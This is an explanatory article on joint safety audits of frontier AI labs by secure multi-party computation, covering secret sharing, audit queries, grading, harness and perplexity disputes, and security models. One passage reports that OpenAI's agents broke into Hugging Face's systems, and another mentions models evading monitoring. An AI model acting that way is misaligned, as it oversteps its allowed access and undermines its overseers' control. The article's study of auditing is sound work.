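# Joint safety audits of frontier AI models by secure multi-party computation: what input privacy guarantees and what it does not

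## What a joint safety audit by secure computation would be

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute an agreed function of their private data while each learns only the result. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in a 1982 paper. In typical uses, hospitals track a disease across all their patients, or employers measure a wage gap without showing each other their payrolls.

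A joint safety audit would apply the same protocols to frontier AI. The companies that develop the most capable models (labs) each keep records of how their models fail in testing. Someone with all of these records could answer questions that no lab can answer alone, and MPC offers a way to get those answers without anyone reading the records.

Such an audit is still a proposal, and as of December 2026 no group of rival labs appears to have run one. The software exists. ORQ, a research platform that Liagouris, Kalavri and Baum (2026) use for teaching in *Secure MPC from a Systems Perspective*, runs database-style queries over secret data. The nearest pilots relied on enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, and paired one lab's model with one outside test set at a time. The first was the small trial in OpenMined's *Secure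 Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) then tested a Google DeepMind model on confidential prompts in *Double Blind Evals*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a general gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" to mean outside experts verifying a company's safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information, including governance records and staff interviews. They think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own claims, and that much of what an auditor needs to see is legitimately confidential. A joint audit by MPC would be far narrower. It would return one agreed statistic about several companies at once, which could feed into a full audit but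 could hardly replace one.

### Four parties and their secrets

A joint audit might involve three labs, A, B and C, and a regulator, R. Each lab has evaluation tables that record how its model did on test prompts. Each row covers one prompt and gives the type of attack and a verdict from a grader, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure. Each lab also has test prompts that its staff wrote and never published. R has private prompts too, perhaps drafted with weapons or cybersecurity specialists, and a severity list that weights each kind of failure by the harm it could do.

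An evaluation table with the failures marked shows roughly which attacks work on a lab's model and gives away some details of its safeguards. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that such details could help outsiders get around the safeguards. They could also help a competitor, because better safeguards make a product easier to deploy.

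Test prompts lose their value once a model has trained on them. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leakage for roughly half of the 31 models it covered. Prompts that pass through a lab's servers can end up in a training set by accident. Bucknall and colleagues say this risk is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and never on the fully private set.

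R has a related reason to keep the severity list secret. A lab that knew the severity weights could fix the heavily weighted failures only in the form R tests for, without fixing the underlying weakness. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars had software that detected the official emissions test and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time.

Legal risk could also discourage labs from taking part. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Labs could plausibly fear penalties here because R takes part in the audit. They may also worry about antitrust law, because rivals who exchange sensitive information can end up colluding even without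 a formal agreement. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks most joint safety work would probably survive a challenge under US law, but that the uncertainty alone can deter labs. MPC should reduce the antitrust risk, because the rivals would exchange only a single agreed figure. It would not remove the risk, because Felstead's concerns also cover what labs might agree to do with a result, such as pausing development together.

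Labs already share some safety information with each other without secure computation. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement in March 2025 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). OpenAI and Anthropic also ran a pilot evaluation exercise together in 2025. In September 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relayed OpenAI's statement that it had been working with both rivals on safety for several weeks. The case for MPC therefore depends on the information labs won't share in these ways, which is most likely the complete table, including the embarrassing rows.

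The clearest use of complete tables is to find out which attacks defeat every lab's model. A's table shows that some attack beats A's model, but not whether A made a mistake or the weakness comes from the way all the labs build models. A can repair its own mistake, but if the weakness is common to all three, a customer gains nothing by switching supplier, and R has an industry-wide problem to deal with.

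Other questions are of the same kind. How many distinct severe failures do the three labs have in total, counting shared ones once? Does one lab fail far more often than the other two on prompts about biological weapons? What is the total harm score if the labs' secret counts are weighted by R's secret weights?

### The outsider who forgets

If there were a perfectly trustworthy outsider, T, the audit would not need cryptography. A, B, C and R would each give T their data privately, and T would compute the agreed function f, announce its value and forget everything else.

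Real institutions can approximate T, but they retain the information they receive. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. Whoever oversees a flow of information becomes an even more knowledgeable party, who could misuse it. An auditor with all three labs' failure tables on one laptop would also be an attractive target for theft.

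MPC does without T. The parties send each other messages that look random, and at the end they hold the value that T would have announced. Informally, the guarantee is that nobody learns anything from the messages that they could not have worked out from their own data and T's announcement. (How much cheating the guarantee survives depends on the protocol.)

The classic illustration is the Millionaires' Problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. Trask and colleagues describe a version in which an enclave acts as T. It takes in both balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. With MPC, the millionaires' own computers carry out the comparison jointly, without a central machine.

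The picture of T also shows what MPC leaves out. T never checks whether A's envelope contains A's real table, and it computes f even if f is badly chosen. A protocol that imitates T perfectly has both defects.

### Adding three secret numbers

The simplest useful f is a sum. Suppose A's model failed on 120 prompts, B's on 80 and C's on 60, and R wants the total. The labs can use additive secret sharing. Each lab splits its count into three random-looking numbers, called shares, that add up to the count modulo 1,000, meaning that dividing their sum by 1,000 leaves the count as the remainder.

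A picks two shares at random between 0 and 999, say 411 and 873. It then chooses the third, 836, so that the total, 411 + 873 + 836 = 2,120, leaves a remainder of 120, A's count, when divided by 1,000. B and C do the same with their counts. Each lab keeps one of its shares and sends one to each of the other two over a private channel.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 1,000 |
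|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 411 | 873 | 836 | 120 |
| B's count | 702 | 95 | 283 | 80 |
| C's count | 158 | 640 | 262 | 60 |
| Subtotal modulo 1,000 | 271 | 608 | 381 | 260 |

Each lab now adds up the shares it holds. A computes 411 + 702 + 158 = 1,271 and keeps 271. B gets 608 and C gets 381. They send these subtotals to R, who adds them to get 1,260 and keeps 260. That is the true total, 120 + 80 + 60, because adding the table by rows or by columns gives the same result.

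The 702 that A received from B tells A nothing about B's count, because B drew the number at random and was equally likely to draw it whatever the count was. Even together, B's shares 702 and 283 are consistent with every count from 0 to 999, each with a different missing share. R sees only subtotals, each of which mixes shares from all three labs.

The modulus is needed to hide the count. If the shares were ordinary positive numbers that added up to 80, a share of 70 would show that the count was at least 70. The modulus must also be larger than any total that could occur, since totals of 260 and 1,260 would both come out as 260.

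Liagouris and colleagues describe a variant in which each of three computing parties holds two of the three shares, so that one party alone cannot reconstruct a number but any two can. They also distinguish the data owners from the machines that compute. The labs could do the computing themselves or send their shares to a few independent servers, run for instance by competing cloud providers, assuming the servers will not pool what they receive. Using independent servers works better with many data owners, but with only four parties either arrangement is conceivable.

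Addition is easy because each party can add its own shares without talking to the others. Finding the attacks that defeat every model requires multiplication. For each attack, each lab enters 1 if its model failed and 0 if it resisted the attack, so the product of the three entries is 1 only when all three models failed. To multiply secret numbers, the computing parties have to exchange messages during the computation, and these exchanges account for much of MPC's overhead.

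The labs could add the three entries and publish the sum for each attack, but this would reveal more than publishing the product. If the sum were 2, a lab whose own model had withstood the attack could infer that both of its rivals' models had failed.

### Input privacy and output privacy

In the worked sum, no lab saw another's count. This property is called input privacy, which means that no party learns more about another's data than the agreed result and its own input imply. If R publishes the 260, A can still subtract its own 120 and learn that B and C had 140 failures between them. If B and C share their counts with each other, they can subtract their combined 140 and get A's count exactly. With only two labs, a published sum would reveal each lab's count to the other without any collusion.

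This is a failure of output privacy, the property that readers of the result cannot work out the data behind it. It does not violate input privacy, because T's announcement would have revealed just as much. The parties have to protect output privacy separately, by choosing a less revealing f, restricting who sees the result, or adding random noise to it.

Bluemke and colleagues treat these as two of five separate problems. The other three are input verification (whether the data come from where they should and have the properties their owner claims), output verification (whether the computation ran as agreed) and flow governance (who has the authority to change the rules). They suggest that groups of organisations could pool information about model safety and accidents, but secrecy alone would not make that information reliable. In their example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat began to malfunction,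 users posted many screenshots on Twitter, some of them photoshopped, and the fakes obscured the real problems. Similarly, if A enters 20 in place of 120 in the worked sum, the protocol protects the false number as well as it would the true one, and R receives a correctly computed total of 160.

### Finished tables or running models

So far the labs have run their tests beforehand, on their own machines, and MPC has only combined the verdicts. A more ambitious design would run the models inside the protocol. A would enter its model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as one secret, R would enter its prompts as another, and the protocol would produce the answers and grade them.

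A count over finished tables takes additions and comparisons on however many rows the labs have, while a large language model performs billions of multiplications or more for every word it writes. Multiplication is the operation that forces the computing parties to communicate. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) rules out both MPC and homomorphic encryption (computing directly on encrypted data) for running such models in the near term. As a practical middle ground, it suggests running the model in an enclave and using cryptography for smaller jobs such as adding up scores.

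The ambitious design, however, would let R test B's model on a prompt B has never seen without R showing B the prompt or B sharing its weights. Combining finished evaluation tables by MPC can't do this, because a table has a row only for a prompt that somebody has already put to the model. To produce that row, either R has to show B the prompt or B has to share its weights, and this exposure happens before the protocol starts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this choice as the historical tradeoff in high-stakes external testing.

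A's private prompts present the same difficulty, because A has results for them only on its own model. A question about all three models can therefore be answered from finished tables only if the labs tested the same attacks, or at least sorted their attacks into the same categories and graded the answers by similar standards. For R's secret prompts, the realistic order is to run the models first, either in an enclave or through ordinary access, which risks leakage, and then use MPC on the verdicts.

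## Writing down the question the parties will compute

Even if A, B and C fix the mismatch between their test sets by all running the same 1,000 prompts, they and R still have to write down the agreed function f. *Senate* (Poddar, Kalra and colleagues, 2020) presents a research platform that runs joint database queries by MPC. Before anyone starts the software, the parties agree on a schema (which columns each table has) and on a query whose result they are all willing to share. This stage, according to the paper, "may involve humans".

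In a safety audit, most of the difficulty falls to the people who specify the function f that the protocol will compute. Cryptography can ensure only that the protocol computes f correctly. The final number can still mislead if f is not what the parties meant, or if it is what they meant but is a poor measure of safety.

### What a security proof takes as given

Poddar and colleagues prove that Senate has malicious security, which protects each honest party even if the others depart from the protocol in any way they like. The proof compares the real protocol with an ideal world in which the parties rely on T, the trusted outsider. Write x for the inputs, I for the set of cheating parties and Π for the protocol. In slightly simplified form, Π is secure if for every feasible attacker Adv in the real world there is an attacker Sim in the ideal world such that

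IDEAL(f, I, Sim, x) ≈ REAL(Π, I, Adv, x)

Each side of the ≈ represents everything the honest parties and the attacker hold at the end, and ≈ means that no feasible computation can tell the two sides apart. An attacker could therefore achieve against T anything that an attacker can achieve against the protocol.

This definition takes the function f as given, so if the parties agree on a function that always outputs 0, a protocol that always outputs 0 is perfectly secure.

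The Senate paper contains a more realistic example, a sample query for hospitals that want to know the most common diseases among patients with a certain gut infection. The printed query counts the records for each diagnosis, sorts the diagnoses by count and keeps the first ten. But SQL, the standard language for database queries, sorts from smallest to largest unless the query includes the word DESC. This one doesn't, so it returns the ten least common diseases. This is surely a slip in an illustration and has no bearing on the cryptography, but a maliciously secure protocol would still compute the query as written, without an error or a leak.

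A query can also differ from what the parties intended without anyone making a mistake. In another of the paper's examples, credit agencies want to find people whose scores differ significantly between agencies. To write the query, somebody has to choose a number to replace "significantly".

A query can also match what everyone intended and still measure the wrong thing. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) present a framework for studying audits that starts with a target attribute, the property the auditor wants to know, and then a measure of how close the auditor's estimate comes to it. In one experiment, the attribute was a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. They could score the estimates because they had trained 1,650 small classifiers and could calculate each one's true gap. Nobody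 has the true figure for how dangerous A's model is, so the parties to a joint audit have to argue for their measure and, at best, compare it later with real incidents.

They need to have this argument before the protocol starts, because afterwards they will have very little information for finding a mistake. If C had coded its failures as 0 and its successes as 1, an analyst who could see C's table would notice at once that its model seemed to fail 94% of the time. In an MPC run, only C sees C's rows. The others would get a pooled failure rate of 38%, when the true figure was under 9%, and could not tell whose table caused the error.

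If the parties can still change f after a run, a lab that dislikes the result could also press for a more favorable definition and a second run. Each extra result discloses a little more about the tables.

### Two queries over four private tables

Each of the 1,000 prompts in the bank has an ID number. Each lab has run every prompt on its own model and holds a table, `results`, with the columns `prompt_id` and `failed`. The value of `failed` is 1 if the grader counted the model's answer as a failure and 0 if not. The failure counts are still 120, 80 and 60.

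R keeps a simple version of its severity list in a table, `severe`, which contains the IDs of the 300 prompts in the bank that R considers most harmful if they succeed. The labs know all 1,000 prompts but not which 300 are on the list.

If someone could lay the four tables side by side, a few of the rows might look like this:

| prompt_id | A failed | B failed | C failed | On R's list | Severe and defeats all three |
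|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0412 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0413 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | no |
| 0414 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 0415 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |

R's main question is how many severe prompts defeat every lab's model. Poddar and colleagues add a vertical bar to SQL to mark who supplies a table, so `results|A` means the `results` table that A holds. In that notation the query is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
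FROM severe|R AS s
JOIN results|A AS a ON a.prompt_id = s.prompt_id
JOIN results|B AS b ON b.prompt_id = s.prompt_id
JOIN results|C AS c ON c.prompt_id = s.prompt_id
WHERE a.failed = 1 AND b.failed = 1 AND c.failed = 1;
```

The three JOIN lines match each ID on R's list with the row for the same prompt in each lab's table. The WHERE line keeps the prompts on which all three models failed, and COUNT returns how many are left. For the example data the answer is 9.

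The query is short, but the parties still have to decide how it handles duplicate and missing prompts. If A's table lists a prompt twice, the joins match it twice and the count is one too high. If B's table lacks a prompt, the query omits it without warning. The parties can require exactly one row per ID or write the query to count distinct IDs.

The second query gives the pooled failure rate, the share of all test runs that ended in a failure:

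```sql
SELECT SUM(failed) AS failures, COUNT(*) AS runs
FROM (
  SELECT prompt_id, failed FROM results|A
  UNION ALL
  SELECT prompt_id, failed FROM results|B
  UNION ALL
  SELECT prompt_id, failed FROM results|C
) AS pooled;
```

It stacks the three tables and returns 260 failures in 3,000 runs, or 8.7%.

The query needs the word ALL because SQL's UNION otherwise deletes duplicate rows, and two labs whose models failed on the same prompt have identical rows for it. Suppose that at least one model fails on 200 of the 1,000 prompts and all three fail on 15. Without ALL, the query would keep one failure row for each of the 200 prompts and one success row for each of the 985 that at least one model passed, giving a failure rate of 200 in 1,185, or 16.9%. Poddar and colleagues state that their own union symbol means combining the rows without removing duplicates, the kind of detail a party could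 easily miss when it approves a query.

Together the two results are evidence about whether the labs share a weakness. If each model's failures fell on the prompts at random and independently of the others', the expected number of severe prompts defeating all three would be 300 × 0.12 × 0.08 × 0.06, or about 0.17. R doesn't know the labs' separate rates but can calculate an upper limit from the pooled rate. Three rates with a fixed average have their largest product when they are equal, so the expected number is at most 300 × 0.087³, or about 0.2. The observed number, 9, is more than forty times that limit.

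Three models may fail on the same prompt because they share a weakness, but there are less interesting explanations. Some prompts are harder than others for any model. A faulty grading rule that marks every answer as a failure will also make all three models fail, so a search for shared failures readily finds broken test items. The labs and R can check the whole bank for faulty rules beforehand, without anyone disclosing a verdict.

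### What counts as a failure

In the example so far, `failed` means the same thing in every table. Suppose instead that C's grader is lenient. When a model first refuses and then gives half of a harmful recipe, A's grader marks a failure and C's does not. Under A's rule, C would have 110 failures instead of 60. The pooled rate would then be 310 in 3,000, or 10.3%.

Both 8.7% and 10.3% are correct outputs of the same query. C's own rate rises much more than the pooled rate, from 6% to 11%, which takes C from the lowest failure rate to nearly the highest. The count of 9 could also rise, but not fall, because the 50 extra failures may include severe prompts that defeat A and B.

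Many labs would use a language model as the grader, because people are slow and expensive. Such a grader misses some failures and flags some harmless answers. Suppose C really has 60 failures, and its grader catches 90% of them but also flags 3% of the 940 harmless answers. C's table would show 82 failures, of which 54 are real and 28 are false. There are this many false alarms because most answers are harmless, so even a small error rate produces a lot of them.

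Using one grader model for all three labs would make the tables comparable. But the grader would also tend to make mistakes on the same prompts in every table, which would inflate the count of shared failures. The parties can at least measure the grader's error rates in advance on a common set of hand-graded answers.

The number of attempts per prompt also matters, because a model's answer to the same prompt varies between runs. A prompt that succeeds 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. If A records a failure when any of ten tries succeeds and B tries each prompt only once, A's model will look far worse than B's even if the two are identical.

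The rate also depends on which prompts are counted in the denominator. C might run a filter that blocks 200 of the prompts before they reach the model. If C counts them as resisted, its rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. If C leaves them out, the rate is 60 in 800, or 7.5%. The lower figure describes the product that customers use, and the higher one describes the model behind the filter. An auditor could reasonably want either, but f has to specify one, and the schema has to let C record a prompt as blocked.

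Finally, the parties need to name the model version. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions end. Because every lab has the bank, a lab could also game the test by patching its model against all 1,000 prompts, even without knowing R's list. R could limit this by having each lab commit to a model version before R releases the bank.

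### The same model at 70.3% and at 100%

The harness, the software that gives a model its task, carries out its actions and keeps its notes, can matter more than any of these choices. A dispute in late 2026 over the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 showed how large the effect can be. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into turn-based games without instructions and leaves it to work out the rules and the goal.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September by the benchmark's makers, reported two headline scores for one model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher figure and described the benchmark as saturated.

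*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) took the opposite view and also reported that ARC Prize had revised five metrics after launch. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, then reached 100%, but only with a provider adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

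Each number has a good argument behind it. A standard harness puts every lab's model under the same conditions, so a difference in scores is more likely to reflect a difference between models. But a model that has to do without its earlier reasoning at every move has a handicap that its developer could remove. Constantin's title probably goes too far, since the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, preserves the model's own work and supplies no solutions, though 100% is still the score of a model and a harness together.

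ARC Prize's results also show that the effect of reasoning effort (how much thinking the model does before it acts) depends on the harness. Going from medium to maximum effort raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 38.6% to 62.7% on the Standard harness, while both effort levels scored between 98% and 99% on the Provider Adapter. Someone who tested only with the adapter would conclude that effort hardly matters.

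The choice of harness should depend on the purpose of the safety audit. If R wants to know what a determined attacker could get out of each model, it should ask for the harness in which that model does best, even if the three harnesses differ. If R wants to compare how well the labs trained their models to refuse, a common harness is fairer. The output of f is not meaningful if each lab chooses its own harness without disclosing it, because the protocol would then add different kinds of measurement, such as A's 70% and B's 100%, and the sum would not be a valid measurement of either kind.

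### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

The other dispute was about whether a precisely defined number measures the right thing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing AI developers and informing shared safety standards. He argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data.

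Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model reads text as a sequence of N tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability p to each token, given the tokens before it. Its loss, L, is the average of −log p over the N tokens, and its perplexity is e to the power L. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

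The idea was for labs to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a first step, while acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands.

That drawback makes perplexity a natural candidate for MPC. Each lab could enter its latest loss as a secret, and f could return a single yes or no on whether any lab has crossed the limit. The computation would take only a few comparisons, but making the answer meaningful would be hard.

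One obstacle is that the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their published loss curves can be compared (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Even on a common text, loss per token would not be comparable if the labs split the text into tokens differently. Suppose A's software divides a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens and B's divides it into 200, and both models have a total loss of 500 over the passage. A's loss per token is 2.0 and B's is 2.5, which gives perplexities of about 7.4 and 12.2, even though the models predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.5 for both.

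The parties can fix this specification error. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for evaluating all the companies.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the proposal and publishing Anthropic's loss curve in return. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but questioned its validity as the measure. Loss measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of its training, so it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

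Kaplan's examples were older OpenAI models, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Kaplan raised two further problems. A lab could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the measured loss worse without making the model worse. A limit on pretraining alone would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models drifting from what people intend. The remedy would be to track, alongside loss, how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

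Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast over time as they did at the open-weight frontier (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading labs, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure it would, especially once a limit gave labs a reason to put everything into the later stages of training.

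Gaming is harder to quantify. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one, and an odd choice of tokens or training objective might not clearly count as a trick. Larsen and colleagues would want technical auditors to read the training code and data. Even so, they think labs should adopt the limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates, and they note that Pachocki's post does not name an adjudicator.

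The two companies' positions are closer than this suggests. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining and comparison across labs among the proposal's difficulties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one tracking measure among several, and Kaplan could probably accept that. But Kaplan's figures show that "no lab has crossed the loss limit" does not mean "no lab has built a more dangerous model". An MPC protocol that reported whether any lab had crossed the limit would be equally secure whichever way the parties read the result.

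### Who approves f, and who may veto it

In practice, MPC gives every data owner a veto, since nobody can compute on a table that its owner won't enter. Labs could use this veto to remove awkward questions. The scope of an ordinary investigation can be limited in a similar way. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, according to Goyal and colleagues. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

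Brundage and colleagues think auditors should define the metrics themselves, not just validate those a company has chosen. They also think companies should get a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. In a joint audit, that would mean a lab should be able to refuse f because the result would disclose too much about its own data, but not because the definition of failure makes its model look bad. The lab should still be able to show that the definition is mistaken.

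R's input needs limits as well. The labs approve the first query without seeing R's list, and if the list held only one prompt, the count would reveal the result for that prompt. The labs can reasonably insist that f reject any list below some minimum length.

None of this can force a lab to take part in a voluntary audit. A lab that loses the argument over grading can still withdraw and cite the risk of disclosure. But if the parties publish who withdrew and at which step, the lab at least exposes itself to public criticism.

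Before anyone enters real data, the parties should also run f on small invented tables and compare the output with an answer they counted by hand. The tables should include a duplicate ID, a missing prompt and a prompt that defeats all three models but is not on R's list. This test would have caught the missing ALL and the wrongly sorted diseases. Senate's compiler helps the parties detect whether they have approved different versions of f. It runs separately at each party and produces the same plan from the same query, so the parties can compare plans before they start.

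| To settle before approving f | In the running example | Who may veto |
|---|---|---|
| The question in one plain sentence, and what R will do with each possible answer | "How many severe prompts defeat all three models?" R opens a joint investigation if the answer is 5 or more | R |
| The meaning of every column and code | One row per prompt ID; 1 means failure; a separate code for a blocked prompt | Any party |
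| The rule for a failure, and the grader | One written rule, one grader version, known error rates on hand-graded answers | R, after hearing the labs' corrections |
| The test conditions | Model version fixed before R releases the bank; same number of attempts; named harness; filters on or off | R, after hearing the labs' corrections |
| The denominator | 1,000 prompts per lab, with blocked prompts counted as resisted | R, after hearing the labs' corrections |
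| The test on invented tables | Output matches the hand count at all four sites, and so does the plan | Any party |
| What the result discloses | One count for all three labs; minimum length for R's list | Each data owner, for its own data |
| When the result lapses | When any lab replaces the version it tested | R |

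## Choosing which cheating the protocol must withstand

Once the parties approve f, they must choose a protocol, and protocols differ in how much cheating they withstand. The worked sum of failure counts is secure only if every lab follows the instructions. Suppose the labs announce their subtotals to everyone, and B waits until A has announced 271 and C 381. B's own subtotal is 608, so B knows that the true total is 260. If B announces 498 instead of 608, everyone else calculates a total of 150.

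B could also have entered a false count at the start, but it would have had to choose that count without knowing the others'. Here it saw the true result before choosing the published one. A protocol with malicious security prevents B from choosing the result in this way.

### The guarantee, symbol by symbol

The simplified form of Senate's definition, which compares the protocol with the trusted outsider T, left out what the attacker already knows before the run. Poddar and colleagues include this prior knowledge, z, and require that for each Adv a single Sim works for every choice of I, x and z:

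IDEAL(f, I, Sim(z), x) ≈ REAL(Π, I, Adv(z), x)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the audit |
|---|---|---|
| x = (x₁, …, xₘ) | The inputs of the m parties | Three evaluation tables and R's list, so m = 4 |
| I | The set of cheating parties | Up to three of the four |
| Adv | An attacker who controls every party in I and can make it send anything, within feasible computing time | B and C running altered software together |
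| z | What the attacker knew beforehand | A leaked copy of A's previous table |
| Sim | An attacker in the ideal world, who has only the cheaters' inputs, z and what T tells the cheaters | B and C dealing with T |
| IDEAL, REAL | What the honest parties and the attacker hold at the end, in each world | R's result, plus everything B and C have worked out |
| ≈ | No feasible computation can tell the two sides apart | No affordable test separates the real run from the ideal one |

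Privacy follows because Sim, without seeing A's table, can produce something that nobody can distinguish from everything Adv collected in the real run. The messages in that run therefore can't have revealed more to Adv than the cheaters' own inputs and the result imply. In Senate, the cheaters also know the query and an upper bound on the number of records each party enters.

The definition also guarantees correctness, because it compares the honest parties' outputs in the real and ideal worlds. In the ideal world, R's output is the value of f on the inputs that T received. If R could get a different value in a real run, comparing the two outputs would distinguish the worlds. The output is guaranteed to be correct only for the inputs supplied, which may be false.

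Finally, the cheaters have to choose their inputs independently of the honest parties' inputs. In the ideal world, they give their inputs to T before T announces anything, so B's trick with the 498 is impossible there, and a secure protocol can't allow it either.

SPDZ, a widely used family of protocols for any number of parties, stops the trick with secret tags. As *Extending the Security of SPDZ with Fairness* (Veldhuizen, Spini and colleagues, 2024) describes, the parties share a random key α that none of them knows, and every shared value x comes with a shared tag, α·x, with all arithmetic modulo a prime. To lower the total from 260 to 150, B would have to lower the tag by 110·α, but B doesn't know α. With a prime as small as 1,009, a guess would work about once in a thousand tries. Real systems use a key so large that a guess has almost no chance of working.

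### What the proof assumes

Senate's theorem covers cheating by up to m − 1 of the m parties, so the protocol protects A even if B, C and R conspire. But the theorem assumes a "static" attacker, which chooses whom to corrupt before the run begins. It doesn't cover an intruder who watches the traffic for an hour and then decides which lab's server to break into, though such an attack may well fail.

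The proof is also "stand-alone", meaning that it covers a single run with nothing else running at the same time. R wants at least two results, the count of shared severe failures and the pooled failure rate. Stand-alone proofs generally carry over to runs that follow one another, but not to runs that overlap. The proof by Veldhuizen and colleagues has the same limit. They don't expect it to cause trouble in practice and suggest that parties who worry about it agree to a single run.

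The proof also assumes that the hash function, a public formula that turns any data into a short fingerprint, behaves as a random oracle, a perfectly random function that everyone can consult. No real hash function does, but cryptographers widely accept this simplification. SPDZ relies on it too, so a buyer who rejected it would have few practical protocols to choose from.

### Would rival labs follow the protocol?

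Semi-honest security is the lower-overhead alternative, and it protects against parties that follow the protocol but study everything they receive. In *CRYPTDough*, Faisal, Lanz and colleagues (2026) present a research platform that offers both semi-honest and malicious security. They think semi-honest security can be enough inside one company, where legal agreements discourage employees from departing from the protocol, while runs between organisations may need malicious security.

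Poddar and colleagues are more critical of semi-honest security. Each party fully controls what its own machines run, so a bank that relies on semi-honest security trusts its competitors with its confidential data. A competitor that deviates from the protocol could extract that data without the bank's knowledge. An outside attacker who takes over an honest competitor's server could do the same.

A legal agreement between labs deters a breach only if somebody can detect it, and a semi-honest protocol has no mechanism for that. Malicious security therefore looks like the sensible minimum for labs that compute on real tables with their own machines, even though it takes longer to run. Semi-honest security is fine for the rehearsal on invented tables.

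### Who would have to collude

The parties also have to decide who does the computing. In Senate and SPDZ, the data owners normally do it themselves, and the guarantee holds even if all but one of them are corrupt. In *ORQ* (Baum and Buxbaum, 2025), the data owners instead send shares to two, three or four servers run by different infrastructure providers, and the guarantee holds if at most one server is corrupt.

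| Who computes | Cheating the protocol withstands | Who could read A's table |
|---|---|---|
| Two outside servers, semi-honest (ABY) | One server that snoops but follows the rules | Both servers together, or perhaps one that breaks the rules |
| Three outside servers, semi-honest (Araki and others' protocol) | One server that snoops but follows the rules | Any two servers, or perhaps one that breaks the rules |
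| Four outside servers, malicious (Fantastic Four) | One server that does anything at all | Any two servers |
| A, B, C and R, malicious (SPDZ, Senate) | Any three parties doing anything at all | Nobody but A |

"Honest majority" is stricter than it sounds when there are four servers. Two honest ones are only half, so three have to be honest.

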